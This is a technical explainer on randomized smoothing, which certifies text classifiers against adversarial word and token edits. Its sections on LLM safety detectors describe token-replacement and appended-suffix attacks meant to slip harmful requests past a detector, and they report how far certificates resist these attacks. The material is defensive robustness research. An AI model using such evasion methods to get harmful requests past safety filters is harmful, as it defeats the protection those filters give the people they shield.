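# Randomized smoothing over discrete word and token perturbations

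## What is certified, and the steps of certifying a text classifier by random edits

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's answers provably stable against small changes to its input. For text, a program makes many copies of the input and randomly alters each one by swapping, hiding, deleting or moving some of the words. An ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a calculation proves that editing up to a certain number of words in the input cannot change the answer. The method matters most for tasks such as spam filtering and content moderation, where people have a reason to evade the classifier.

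### How a few words change a label

A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, correctly labels the sentence "A worthwhile way to spend two hours." as positive. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, show that replacing "spend" with "expend", or the first "o" in "worthwhile" with a zero, changes the label to negative. Such altered texts are usually called adversarial examples.

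Programs that search for these changes find them easily. In *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), one such program reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, from 91% to 20.1%. A newer attack, in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51% on reviews averaging 20 words, but it replaced about a fifth of the words. Larger models are also vulnerable: in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), about 71% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded on reviews of that length, although the attacker could submit just 50 queries per review and saw only the label.

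When Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label reviews that their method had altered to fool BERT, the volunteers gave the original label about 70% of the time for short reviews and 91% for long ones. Replacing words with supposed synonyms therefore probably changes the meaning of short texts fairly often, which makes some of these successes less convincing.

Training a classifier on attacked texts, the obvious defence, helps only a little. Zeng and colleagues found that a news classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, classified 93.9% of ordinary texts correctly, but only 15.8% under one well-known attack. Training on attacked examples raised accuracy under attack to 23.7%. Even a defence that withstands every known attack may fail against a new one. Ruling that out by testing would require trying every change an attacker could make.

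Checking every variant is infeasible even for a 20-word text. Suppose each word has eight acceptable substitutes, the upper limit used in the experiments in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). Counting the original word, each position has nine options, which makes 9^20 texts, or about 1.2 × 10^19. A machine that classified a million texts per second would need about 385,000 years. IMDB reviews are longer, and the paper reports a median of 10^31 possible variants and a maximum of 10^271 for them.

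Exhaustive search works against a weak enough attacker. If the attacker can change at most three of the 20 words, with eight substitutes for each, there are only 596,001 texts to check. But if the attacker can substitute any word from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more than 10^17 texts with exactly three words changed.

### The vote and its guarantee

The *base classifier* is the ordinary model that labels each altered copy. The copies come from a *smoothing distribution*, a rule that fixes how likely each possible copy of a given text is. The *vote share* of a label is the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a random copy. The *smoothed classifier* returns the label with the largest vote share. In symbols, with f for the base classifier, x for the text and Z for a random copy of it,

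g(x) = the label c for which P[f(Z) = c] is largest.

Zeng and colleagues give a small example. Somebody has changed "I really like the movie" into "I truly like this movie", and the smoothing distribution hides two of the five words at random. Five of the possible copies, with the labels from their illustration, are:

| Copy | Label from the base classifier |
|---|---|
| I ___ like ___ movie | positive |
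| I truly ___ this ___ | negative |
| ___ truly like ___ movie | positive |
| I ___ ___ this movie | neutral |
| ___ truly like this ___ | positive |

Positive wins with three of the five votes. The first copy, "I ___ like ___ movie", could equally well have come from the unaltered sentence, and the base classifier gives identical copies the same label, whichever text they came from. The more copies two texts share, the less their vote shares can differ, and the proof depends on a limit on that difference.

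A *certificate* is a proof that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every text in a stated set around the input. The *certified radius* is the largest number of word edits for which a certificate holds at that input. A text of ordinary length has too many randomly edited copies to classify them all, so one estimates the vote share from a sample, and the certificate holds at a stated confidence level, such as 95%.

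The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the base classifier, which may well misclassify some texts inside the certified radius when applied to them directly. A company that computes certificates but deploys the base classifier alone to save time therefore has no guarantee. Because the proof does not depend on the base classifier's inner workings, the base classifier can be any size.

A certificate covers only the stability of a label, so a wrong label can also be certified. Each certificate applies to a single text. A missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists, because the calculation assumes the worst base classifier that fits the observed votes.

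Three accuracy figures recur in the literature:

- *Clean accuracy* is the share of unattacked test texts that the classifier labels correctly.
- *Accuracy under attack* is the share it still labels correctly after a particular attack program has done its work.
- *Certified accuracy* is the share with both a correct label and a certificate for a stated set of edits.

Suppose a smoothed classifier mislabels two of five test texts and certifies the other three at radii of 1, 2 and 3 words. Its clean accuracy is 60%, and its certified accuracy is 60% for one edit, 40% for two and 20% for three.

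For a given classifier and set of permitted edits, the true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. Nobody can compute it exactly, and accuracy under attack may overstate it because a better attack may be found. The result of Ye and colleagues drew attention because their smoothed BERT classifier had a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, while the ordinary one kept only 20.1% under a single attack. The 87.35% holds for every attack, known or unknown, that draws its replacements from their list of synonyms.

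### Whom the certificate is meant to stop

The most restricted attacker in the literature can only replace words using a synonym table, a fixed list of each word's *synonym set*, the words that may take its place. Ye and colleagues build their table from word vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together for words with similar uses, and include pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The attacker can change every word of the text at once, as long as each replacement comes from the table.

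The defender has to know the synonym table, which Zeng and colleagues reasonably call unrealistic. Some attack programs use up to 50 synonyms per word, others use BERT to propose replacements for each context, and others misspell words.

A stronger attacker can replace a limited number of words with anything, including misspellings. *Hamming distance* measures these changes by counting the positions at which two texts of equal length have different words. This measure doesn't require guessing which words the attacker will use, but it also covers changes such as "good" to "bad", where keeping the same label would be a mistake.

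Neither assumption allows for an attacker who adds a word. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out that one inserted word voids any certificate that covers only replacements. They instead use *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. In their example, the smoothed classifier labels an email as spam with a certified radius of 3. An existing attack had fooled an unprotected model on the same email by inserting words, at an edit distance of 2, so the certificate rules out that attack.

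Attackers can also move words around. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, treat reordering as an operation of its own beside substitution, insertion and deletion, and cite an average loss of accuracy of 15.4% for BERT from reordering alone. Edit distance has no separate entry for a move and counts it as a deletion plus an insertion. The two distances can come far apart:

| Original | Altered | Hamming distance | Edit distance |
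|---|---|---|---|
| I really like the movie | I truly like this movie | 2 | 2 |
| I really like the movie | I like the movie | undefined (lengths differ) | 1 |
| honestly I like the movie | I like the movie honestly | 5 | 2 |

For texts of equal length, the edit distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, so a certificate for three edits of any type also covers three replacements, but not the reverse. A certificate against any number of listed synonyms can't be ranked with these two because it protects against a different kind of change. It covers an attacker who swaps all 20 words of a text for listed synonyms, which is far outside a radius of 3 by either distance.

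### From noisy pixels to edited words

The method began with images, and its first proof came from research on differential privacy, a way of adding randomness to a computation on a database so that altering one row barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as the database and its pixels as the rows. They added a layer of random noise to an image classifier, averaged its scores over many draws of the noise, and checked for each image whether the top label's score was far enough ahead that no small change to the pixels could change the label.

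Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its present name and a sharper guarantee. They add Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel. If the winning label has vote share p_A and the runner-up p_B, the label is safe against every change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

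R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can never justify a larger radius.

None of this transfers directly to words. Adding noise of 3.7 to a pixel with brightness 120 gives a slightly brighter pixel, but adding 3.7 to "movie" is meaningless. Numbering the vocabulary does not help, because the word with the next number is usually unrelated. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, add that the usual distances for images assume inputs of a fixed size, while sentences vary in length.

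One solution is to add the noise to the word vectors, as Zhang and colleagues do for insertions, but the resulting guarantee is about vectors and must be translated back into words. The other is to replace numerical noise with random edits that swap, hide, delete or reorder whole words. *CluCERT* (2025) extends this second approach to large language models, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines random token changes with continuous noise for inputs that have both a discrete and a continuous part. Classifiers small enough to analyse internally can instead be certified deterministically with interval bound propagation (IBP), which Jia and colleagues used to compute lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer.

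### The work in order

The first three steps happen once per classifier, the last three for every text.

1. **Fix the attacker.** Decide which edits are allowed and what counts as one word. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues split texts at spaces to count the attacker's edits, whatever smaller pieces the model itself may use.
2. **Choose the smoothing distribution.** A text and its edited versions must produce many of the same copies. The random edits need not be of the attacker's type: as the *AdaptDel* paper explains, random deletion alone can yield certificates against insertions and substitutions too. Heavier alteration creates more overlap and leaves the base classifier less to read.
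3. **Train the base classifier on altered copies.** A model that has seen only intact sentences tends to do badly when most of the words are gone, and then the vote is too close to certify anything.
4. **Sample.** Draw a first batch of copies to find the leading label, then a larger one to estimate its vote share. Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 and 5,000 copies. The result to carry forward is a cautious lower limit on the vote share, not the raw percentage.
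5. **Bound the damage.** Work out how far a given number of edits could lower the vote share at worst. If each copy of a 20-word review keeps four random words and hides the rest, one replaced word shows up in a fifth of the copies, so it can cost at most 0.20. For two replaced words the figure is 0.37, and for three it is 0.51.
6. **Read the radius.** Find the largest number of edits that still leaves the vote share above one half. From a lower limit of 0.93, one edit leaves 0.73, two leave 0.56 and three leave 0.42, so the certified radius is 2. If the lower limit is not above one half to begin with, the procedure abstains and that text gets no certificate.

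## Deriving a certificate when the random edits come from a finite set

To bound the damage from an attacker's edits, we need the lowest vote share the winning label could have after them. We can compute this share exactly when the random edits come from a finite set, such as the words of a vocabulary.

### The worst base classifier

Let P(z) be the probability that the smoothing distribution produces the copy z from the original text, and Q(z) the probability that it produces z from the edited text. The defender chose the smoothing distribution, so they know both. They don't know how the base classifier labels each possible copy, only the vote share p of the winning label under P.

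Write h(z) for the probability that the base classifier gives copy z the winning label. For an ordinary classifier this is 0 or 1. The vote share is then the sum of h(z)P(z) on the original text, and the sum of h(z)Q(z) on the edited one. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, deal with the unknown h by assuming the worst:

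minimise Σ h(z)Q(z), subject to Σ h(z)P(z) = p and 0 ≤ h(z) ≤ 1.

The real base classifier is one of the candidates for h, so its vote share on the edited text can't be below this minimum. If the minimum is above one half for every text the attacker could produce, the attacker can't change the label.

### Sorting the copies

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe this as a fractional knapsack problem in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. In the textbook version, someone fills a bag of limited capacity with goods of the highest possible total value and may take part of an item. Here the items are the copies, each with a weight P(z) and a value Q(z), and the bag must hold a weight of exactly p with the lowest possible total value. The solution is to take the copies in increasing order of Q(z)/P(z), and to take only a fraction of the last one if it does not fit.

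No other choice does better. If an h leaves out part of a copy with ratio 0.5 but includes part of a copy with ratio 2, moving 0.01 of weight from the second copy to the first keeps p the same and lowers the quantity being minimized by 0.015, so the original h was not the minimum. This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for telling which of two distributions produced an observation. Chen and colleagues also recover the Gaussian formula for images from it.

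Take the smallest possible case, a text of one word and a vocabulary of three. The smoothing distribution keeps the word with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks one of the other two, with probability 0.3 each. The attacker has swapped the word for one of those two. With p = 0.9, the sorted solution is:

| The copy shows | P | Q | Q/P | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original word | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |
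| the third word | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| the attacker's word | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 2/3 |

The lowest possible vote share is 0.3 + 0.3 + (2/3 × 0.4), or about 0.867. It is often quicker to calculate the share of votes that go to other labels. Under P this share is 0.1, and at worst all of it comes from texts containing the attacker's word. Those texts are about 1.33 times as likely under Q, so the share rises to about 0.133, which again leaves 0.867 for the original label.

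A simpler bound uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It equals the sum of P(z) − Q(z) over the copies z for which P is larger. In the example, P is larger only for the original word, and the distance is 0.1. No vote share can fall by more than this, so the bound is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

This is lower than 0.867 because it assumes an impossible classifier. The label's probability can fall by the full 0.1 only if the classifier assigns the label to every copy with the original word and to no copy with the attacker's word. But copies with the attacker's word make up 30% under P, so p could then be at most 0.7. The two bounds agree for any p between 0.4 and 0.7.

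Although the two bounds differ, they certify the same texts under a majority vote in this example, because both require p to be above 0.6. The sorted bound can certify more when the decision threshold is far from one half.

Chen and colleagues show by scaling that the minimum never falls when p rises, so the cautious lower limit from the sampling step can safely replace p. For example, multiplying the worst h for a share of 0.9 by 8/9 gives a permitted h for a share of 0.8, and this scaling does not increase the quantity being minimized.

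The fractional solution can label two thirds of a copy, which is impossible for a base classifier that always gives the same copy the same label. Restricting h to 0 and 1 gives what Chen and colleagues call a 0-1 knapsack problem, and the bound can't get worse and may improve. In the three-word example it rises to 1, because only the full set of copies has a total probability of at least 0.9. For a realistic text, the gain is at most the probability of a single copy under Q, which is usually tiny, and the exact calculation may take exponential time. Chen and colleagues use the fractional version in all their reported certificates.

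### Grouping copies with the same ratio

A 20-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible copies, far too many to sort. However, the order among copies with the same ratio doesn't matter, because only the total weight that h takes from them counts. One can therefore group the copies by ratio, add up the probabilities in each group, and sort the groups.

Lee and colleagues apply this to *uniform replacement*, which keeps each word with probability 1 − β and otherwise replaces it with a different vocabulary word chosen uniformly at random. If the vocabulary has V words, each replacement has probability β/(V − 1). The three-word example is the case V = 3 and β = 0.6.

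At the positions that the attacker left alone, P and Q contain the same factors, which cancel in the ratio. At an edited position there are three possibilities:

- The copy shows the original word. This multiplies Q/P by β/(V − 1) and divides it by 1 − β.
- The copy shows the attacker's word, which has the opposite effect.
- The copy shows any other word, and the ratio stays the same.

The ratio depends only on how many more of the attacker's words than original words the copy shows at the edited positions. With d edited words this difference runs from −d to d, so there are 2d + 1 groups. For two edited words, again with V = 3 and β = 0.6, the groups are:

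| Attacker's words minus original words | P | Q | Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.78 |

If p is 0.9, the missing 0.1 of the votes covers all copies with a difference of 2, plus copies with a difference of 1 that have a total probability of 0.01. Under Q, these copies have a probability of 0.16 + 0.013 = 0.173, which leaves a vote share of 0.827. The total variation distance is 0.13, which gives a bound of 0.9 − 0.13 = 0.77.

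This calculation does not depend on which words the attacker chose or where they are in the text, so one calculation for each d covers every attack of that size on every text. Lee and colleagues therefore compute the threshold vote share for each d in advance, then certify a text by comparing the lower limit on its vote share with these thresholds. In the example, the label needs a vote share above 0.600 for one edit, 0.630 for two and 0.663 for three. If the lower limit is 0.65, the certified radius is 2.

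The first version of this calculation, by Lee and colleagues, was slow because it counted changes over the whole input, which can produce up to (n + 1)² groups for n positions. On the ImageNet photo dataset, each combination of noise level and radius took about four days. They also had to use very large integers, because the probabilities were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic and rounding could have made a certificate false.

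Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, realised that only the edited positions need counting. They obtained the same certified accuracy on ImageNet, 54% for one changed colour value and 18% for seven, in 2.5 milliseconds. An earlier shortcut by other researchers took 28 milliseconds, but it used a looser bound and certified only 36% for one change and 0% for seven. The improvement is particularly useful for text because the older method would need a new calculation for each text length.

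### Masking, and why a large vocabulary makes no difference

When the smoothing distribution replaces words with a mask token, the sorting is trivial. A copy of the original text that shows an original word at an edited position can't come from the edited text, so Q is 0 and the ratio is 0. If the mask covers every edited position, the copy is equally likely from both texts and the ratio is 1. Copies that show one of the attacker's words have probability 0 under P, so setting h to 0 there leaves the vote share unchanged.

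The worst h first includes all the copies with ratio 0, and everything beyond that counts in full. The vote share therefore falls by at most the probability that at least one edited word stays visible, which is 1 − β^d if each word is masked independently with probability β. This probability is also the total variation distance, so the two bounds coincide. They also coincide for the synonym replacements of Ye and colleagues, who subtract a single term for the lack of overlap, and for random deletion at a fixed rate in *CERT-ED*. *AdaptDel* varies the deletion rate, so it needs a knapsack calculation again.

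Chen and colleagues prove that uniform replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking for the same vote share and the same β, as long as β is at most 1 − 1/V. They also prove that the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. With β = 0.6, p = 0.9 and one edited word, it disappears quickly:

| Smoothing distribution | Lowest possible vote share |
|---|---|
| Uniform replacement, 3 words | 0.867 |
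| Uniform replacement, 5 words | 0.733 |
| Uniform replacement, 10 words | 0.567 |
| Uniform replacement, 100 words | 0.506 |
| Uniform replacement, 50,000 words | 0.50001 |
| Masking | 0.500 |

The advantage comes from copies in which a random replacement happens to be the attacker's word. With 50,000 words to choose from, this almost never happens. In practice, the better choice is whichever type of damage the base classifier copes with more easily, since that determines p. Chen and colleagues certified an average of 1.82 replaced tokens with masking and 1.54 with uniform replacement for one model, Llama-3-8B, and for GPT-4o the two were almost equal. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text.)

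### Two labels and more than two

A label with more than half the votes always wins, but a majority is necessary only when there are two labels. A news classifier might give "sport" 48% of the votes, "politics" 22%, and the rest to several other topics. A rule that requires a majority cannot certify this prediction, even though "sport" leads by 26 percentage points.

The sharper condition compares the lowest possible share of the winner with the highest possible share of the runner-up. Bojchevski and colleagues find the runner-up's maximum with the same sorted list, starting from the highest ratio. With masking, the winner loses at most the total variation distance, and the runner-up gains at most the same amount. The label is therefore safe if the lead is more than twice that distance, which is the condition Ye and colleagues use. If the distance is 0.1, "sport" is safe because its lead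 of 0.26 is larger than 0.2. With two labels, this condition is equivalent to the one-half rule.

The sharper multi-class condition requires the defender to estimate a lower limit for the winner and an upper limit for every other label, all of which must hold at once. Bojchevski and colleagues divide the allowed probability of error by the number of labels, which makes each limit more cautious. The one-half rule therefore sometimes gives a larger radius, but they found the multi-class condition better in most of their experiments. Lee and colleagues kept to the one-half rule because it is difficult to estimate all the limits together.

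Some applications only need a label to stay among the k labels with the most votes, rather than receive the most votes. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) certifies this weaker property for masked images. It also divides the possible copies into regions and applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

### What "tight" means

Papers in this field often call their certificate tight, meaning that nobody can prove a higher minimum vote share on the edited text from p alone, because some base classifier has vote share p on the original text and exactly that minimum on the edited one. The certified radius may still be much smaller than the real one for the classifier in use.

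Lee and colleagues measured the difference on images of handwritten digits in which every pixel is either black or white. Each image has 784 pixels, few enough to try every change to one or two of them. For one changed pixel, the certified accuracy was 92.1% and the exhaustive search gave 95.4%. For two, they were 77.4% and 92.6%, so the certificate missed about a sixth of the images that were safe against two changes.

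The reason is that, under uniform replacement, the worst base classifier only compares the number of original words in a copy with the number of the attacker's words. A trained classifier is unlikely to behave like that. Any further fact about the real classifier rules out some candidates for h, so the minimum can only stay the same or rise.

Two experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest the gain can be large. In the first, they added Gaussian noise to the digit images and rounded every pixel back to black or white before passing the image to the network. Accounting for the rounding raised the certificate's average radius from 1.80 to 3.46 pixels for the same network. In the second, they used decision trees that use each input feature at most once, for which the exact worst case can be calculated. The predicted probability in the worst case differed from the general bound by an average of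 0.36 for one changed feature and 0.40 for two, which are very large differences for a probability.

Usable facts about a large neural network are much harder to find. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the vote share at several reference texts instead of one. Each measurement would add an equation that h must satisfy. Sorting would probably no longer solve the problem, and they leave a practical algorithm to future work. Another option is to limit how fast the network's output can change, but such limits are also difficult to establish for large models.

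### Different noise for what is present and what is absent

Some classifiers ignore word order and represent a text as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each vocabulary word that occurs in it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word review has at most 20 ones and at least 49,980 zeros. If the smoothing distribution flips each entry with probability 1%, it adds about 500 random words to the review, which far outnumber the original 20.

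Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities, one for deleting a present word and one for adding an absent word. They call this *sparsity-aware* smoothing. The certificate also has two radii, one for words the attacker deletes and one for words the attacker adds. The copies still fall into groups of equal ratio, and there is one more group than the total number of changes.

They tested this on a network of scientific papers in which each paper carries such a word list. With a single flip probability of 10%, the largest that kept accuracy reasonable, the average radius was about two words for both additions and deletions. With a 60% probability of deleting a word and a 1% probability of adding one, it rose to ten deletions or 3.4 additions. Most text classifiers today don't have this problem because they read words in order and have exactly one word at each position. The more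 general idea still applies to them, because noise that treats all words alike often destroys the few that determine the label. Chen and colleagues name noise that depends on the content as an open problem.

### Certificates for language models

Chen and colleagues apply the knapsack bound to safety detectors, which are language models that judge whether a user's request is harmful. The certificate gives the number of tokens an attacker can replace in a harmful request while the smoothed detector still flags it. On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a detector based on GPT-4o with uniform replacement had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens.

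This figure is for a decision threshold of 0.000046, far below one half. The smoothed detector flags a request if its average harmfulness score over the random copies reaches that threshold, so about one clearly harmful copy in 22,000 is enough. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by checking harmless prompts from another collection, but they note that this does not reliably estimate how often the detector would flag harmless requests in general. That rate probably matters as much as the radius to anyone who wants to use such a detector.

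The low threshold is essential because the smoothing is light. With β = 0.1 and masking, a replaced token stays visible in 90% of the copies, so a single replacement can lower the score by 0.9. The detector must score above 0.9 on the original request to certify one replacement, and above 0.99 to certify two. Even a perfect detector would have a guaranteed score of no more than 0.1 after the attack, so a majority vote could never certify anything at this noise level. Chen and colleagues also found that raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero in six test configurations.

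A radius much larger than two tokens would often be wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens in each request have to lose their information before the harmful meaning is gone. By their estimate, a perfect judge would on average keep the same answer for up to 2.12 changed tokens. The same reasoning limits the method. If K tokens carry the harmful meaning, a sensible detector will not flag a copy in which all K are hidden, which happens with probability β^K. The detector's score on the original request is then at most 1 − β^K, which with masking is never enough to certify K or more replacements.

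Attackers often leave the request intact and append tokens to it. For this case, Chen and colleagues keep the first ten tokens fixed, add padding at the end, and randomly alter the rest with β = 0.25. The average radius for a Llama-3-8B detector was 6.57 tokens with masking and 6.41 with uniform replacement. These radii apply only to replacements within the padded region, so they don't guarantee that the detector withstands every six-token suffix. Neither setting covers insertions or deletions in general.

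### Text and image together

Some detectors judge a text and an image together, because a harmless caption and a harmless photograph can be hateful in combination. An attacker can both replace some tokens and slightly alter the pixels. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* covers this case, using Gaussian noise for the image.

Certifying the text and the image separately and then combining the results fails, and a small example shows why. The example again uses the three-word vocabulary, with p = 0.65, and the attacker can also change the image by a Euclidean length of r = 0.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

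| Attack | Lowest possible vote share |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.550 |
| Image only | 0.534 |
| Text and image | 0.498 |

Each certificate is valid for its own attack, but an attack on both text and image can bring the label's probability below one half. Substituting the text bound of 0.550 into the image formula is also valid, but it gives a lower bound of only 0.431. The hybrid certificate gives the exact minimum of 0.498.

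It does so by sorting pairs of a text copy and a noisy image. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the ratio Q/P of a pair is the ratio for the text multiplied by the ratio for the image. The worst base classifier gives the label to every pair with a ratio up to some cut-off t. Write γ(z) for the text ratio Q(z)/P(z), and Φ for the normal distribution function. The cut-off is the value of t that solves

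Σ P(z) · Φ( (σ/r) · ln(t/γ(z)) + r/(2σ) ) = p,

and the lowest possible vote share is then

Σ Q(z) · Φ( (σ/r) · ln(t/γ(z)) − r/(2σ) ).

With text alone, many copies have the same ratio, and the solution may have to include a fraction of them. The Gaussian noise removes these ties because the image ratio varies continuously. The left side of the first equation rises steadily with t, so there is exactly one solution, which can be found by bisection. To guard against rounding errors, the procedure uses the lower end of the final interval. The sums run over groups of equal ratio, as before. The calculation reduces to the knapsack bound for text if r is zero, and to the Gaussian formula for images if the attacker does not change the text.

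For the text, the paper considers uniform replacement and masking, which it calls the uniform and absorbing kernels. It recommends uniform replacement against appended text, arguing that the masking bound deteriorates too fast as more tokens are added. This seems a weak reason, because the two bounds are almost identical for a vocabulary of realistic size, and masking did slightly better when Chen and colleagues tested appended text.

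The experiments used LLaVA-Guard, a safety detector for images and text, on memes whose text and image are harmless separately but not together. For appended text, the combined certificate was only slightly weaker. Its average image radius was 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers the image alone, and its average number of tokens was 3.07 instead of 3.26. These averages cover only the roughly 100 memes for which at least one method could certify something, so they are a poor guide to the typical meme. The detector also used the same very low threshold of 0.000046.

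Results were much worse when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text. The average fell to 0.33 tokens, from 1.02 for text alone. Most of the difficulty comes from the base classifier. With a quarter of all tokens replaced at random, the smoothed detector classified only about a third of the memes correctly, compared with about 94% when the random replacements affected only the appended part.

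## Replacing words at random with synonyms

If an attacker swaps words for synonyms, the defender can make the random copies in a similar way. SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, replaces words at random with related words and takes a vote. Its certificate requires only the vote shares and a table of overlaps between word lists. The defender can compute this table once for the whole vocabulary.

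### Two lists for every word

Besides the attacker's synonym set, SAFER gives each word a *perturbation set*, which is usually larger. The smoothing distribution draws a random replacement for the word from this perturbation set.

Both lists come from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. Ye and colleagues therefore first adjust the vectors with two published procedures, so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. The threshold of 0.8 for synonyms applies to the adjusted vectors.

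Ye and colleagues build perturbation sets by following chains of synonyms. If "great" is a synonym of "good", and "good" of "decent", then "great" and "decent" belong to the same group even if they are not synonyms of each other. A word's perturbation set is its whole group if the group has at most K words, and otherwise the K members most similar to the word. They use K = 100 unless they say otherwise.

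The limit K is there because a chain of synonyms can lead to words far in meaning from the original. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so a word two links away can have a similarity of only 0.28 to the original, and a word three links away can have a negative one.

To make a copy, the program independently replaces each word with a member of its perturbation set, chosen uniformly at random. The set includes the word itself, so the word sometimes stays the same. A word without synonyms always stays the same.

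### From overlap to certificate

An invented thesaurus with K = 4 shows how the certificate works. "Movie", "film" and "picture" form a group of three, which is within the limit of K, but "great" belongs to a group of six, which exceeds it.

| Word | Perturbation set |
|---|---|
| great | great, terrific, superb, good |
| good | good, great, nice, decent |
| movie | movie, film, picture |
| film | movie, film, picture |

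The text "great movie" has 4 × 3 = 12 equally likely copies. If the attacker changes it to "good film", there are again 12, and the six that begin with "great" or "good" are also copies of the original. Synonyms always belong to the same group, so their perturbation sets are the same size, and any copy the two texts share is equally likely for both. The vote share can therefore fall by at most the total probability of the copies that only the original text has, which is 6/12 = 0.5 here.

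In general, the overlap of a word x is the smallest share of its perturbation set P_x that it has in common with the perturbation set of any of its synonyms x′:

q_x = min |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|.

In the example, "great" has an overlap of 0.5 and "movie" has an overlap of 1. The overlaps of different words multiply, because the program draws the replacements independently. An attacker who can change R words does the most damage by choosing the R words with the smallest overlaps, so no label's vote share can change by more than

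B = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R,

where q₁ to q_R are the R smallest overlaps in the text. As before, the label is safe if its lead is larger than twice this bound, 2B.

Suppose a review contains ten replaceable words with an overlap of 0.98 each, and the attacker can change all of them. Then B = 1 − 0.98^10 = 0.183, and the lead must exceed 0.366. A vote of 70% to 30% gives a lead of 0.40, which is enough, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. With twelve such words, the lead would have to exceed 0.431, and the same vote would not give a certificate.

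Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, so the product of the overlaps must stay above one half. It can include up to 34 words with an overlap of 0.98, but only six with an overlap of 0.9. With K = 100, a word whose overlap is below 1 has an overlap of at most 0.99, so the product can include at most 68 such words. The IMDB reviews that Zhang and colleagues used in *Text-CRS* average 215 words. If the attacker can change every word, a review of that length can get a certificate only if most of its words have an overlap of 1.

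### Words that cost nothing

If a word's whole synonym group fits into K, every member of the group has the same perturbation set, namely the group itself. For example, whether the text contains "movie" or "film", the program replaces the word with "movie", "film" or "picture", each with probability one third. The smoothed classifier's output therefore doesn't depend on which of the three was in the text, and an attacker gains nothing by swapping one for another. The overlap is 1, so multiplying by it leaves B unchanged.

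For these words, the protection extends beyond the synonyms listed in the table to every word in the group, including those linked to the original only through a chain of synonyms. If a text contains only such words and words without synonyms, B is 0 and any lead is enough.

The drawback of a larger K is that the copies contain looser replacements. If K is 6 instead of 4 in the example, switching to "great" carries no penalty either, but a third of the copies now begin with "nice" or "decent". These words are weaker praise, so the base classifier recognises an enthusiastic review less reliably.

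Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off on IMDB with a small convolutional network, and the attacker could change every word:

| K | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

Certified accuracy is almost the same at both ends of the table. With K = 20, the classifier is good, but the overlaps are too small to certify many of its predictions. Almost every correct answer is certified with K = 1,000, but the classifier is poor for a two-label task, where guessing gets 50%. Increasing K up to 100 barely lowers clean accuracy. The best K is uncertain because the difference between K = 100 and K = 250 is only about 15 of the 1,250 test reviews.

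Ye and colleagues also tried other base classifiers. With K = 100, a network that reads single characters reached a certified accuracy of 82.03%, and BERT reached the 87.35% mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues later ran SAFER with BERT and the same K and got 82.8% on 500 reviews. Their training, test sample and confidence level all differed from Ye's, so a gap of a few points is not surprising, but 87.35% is probably at the upper end of what to expect.

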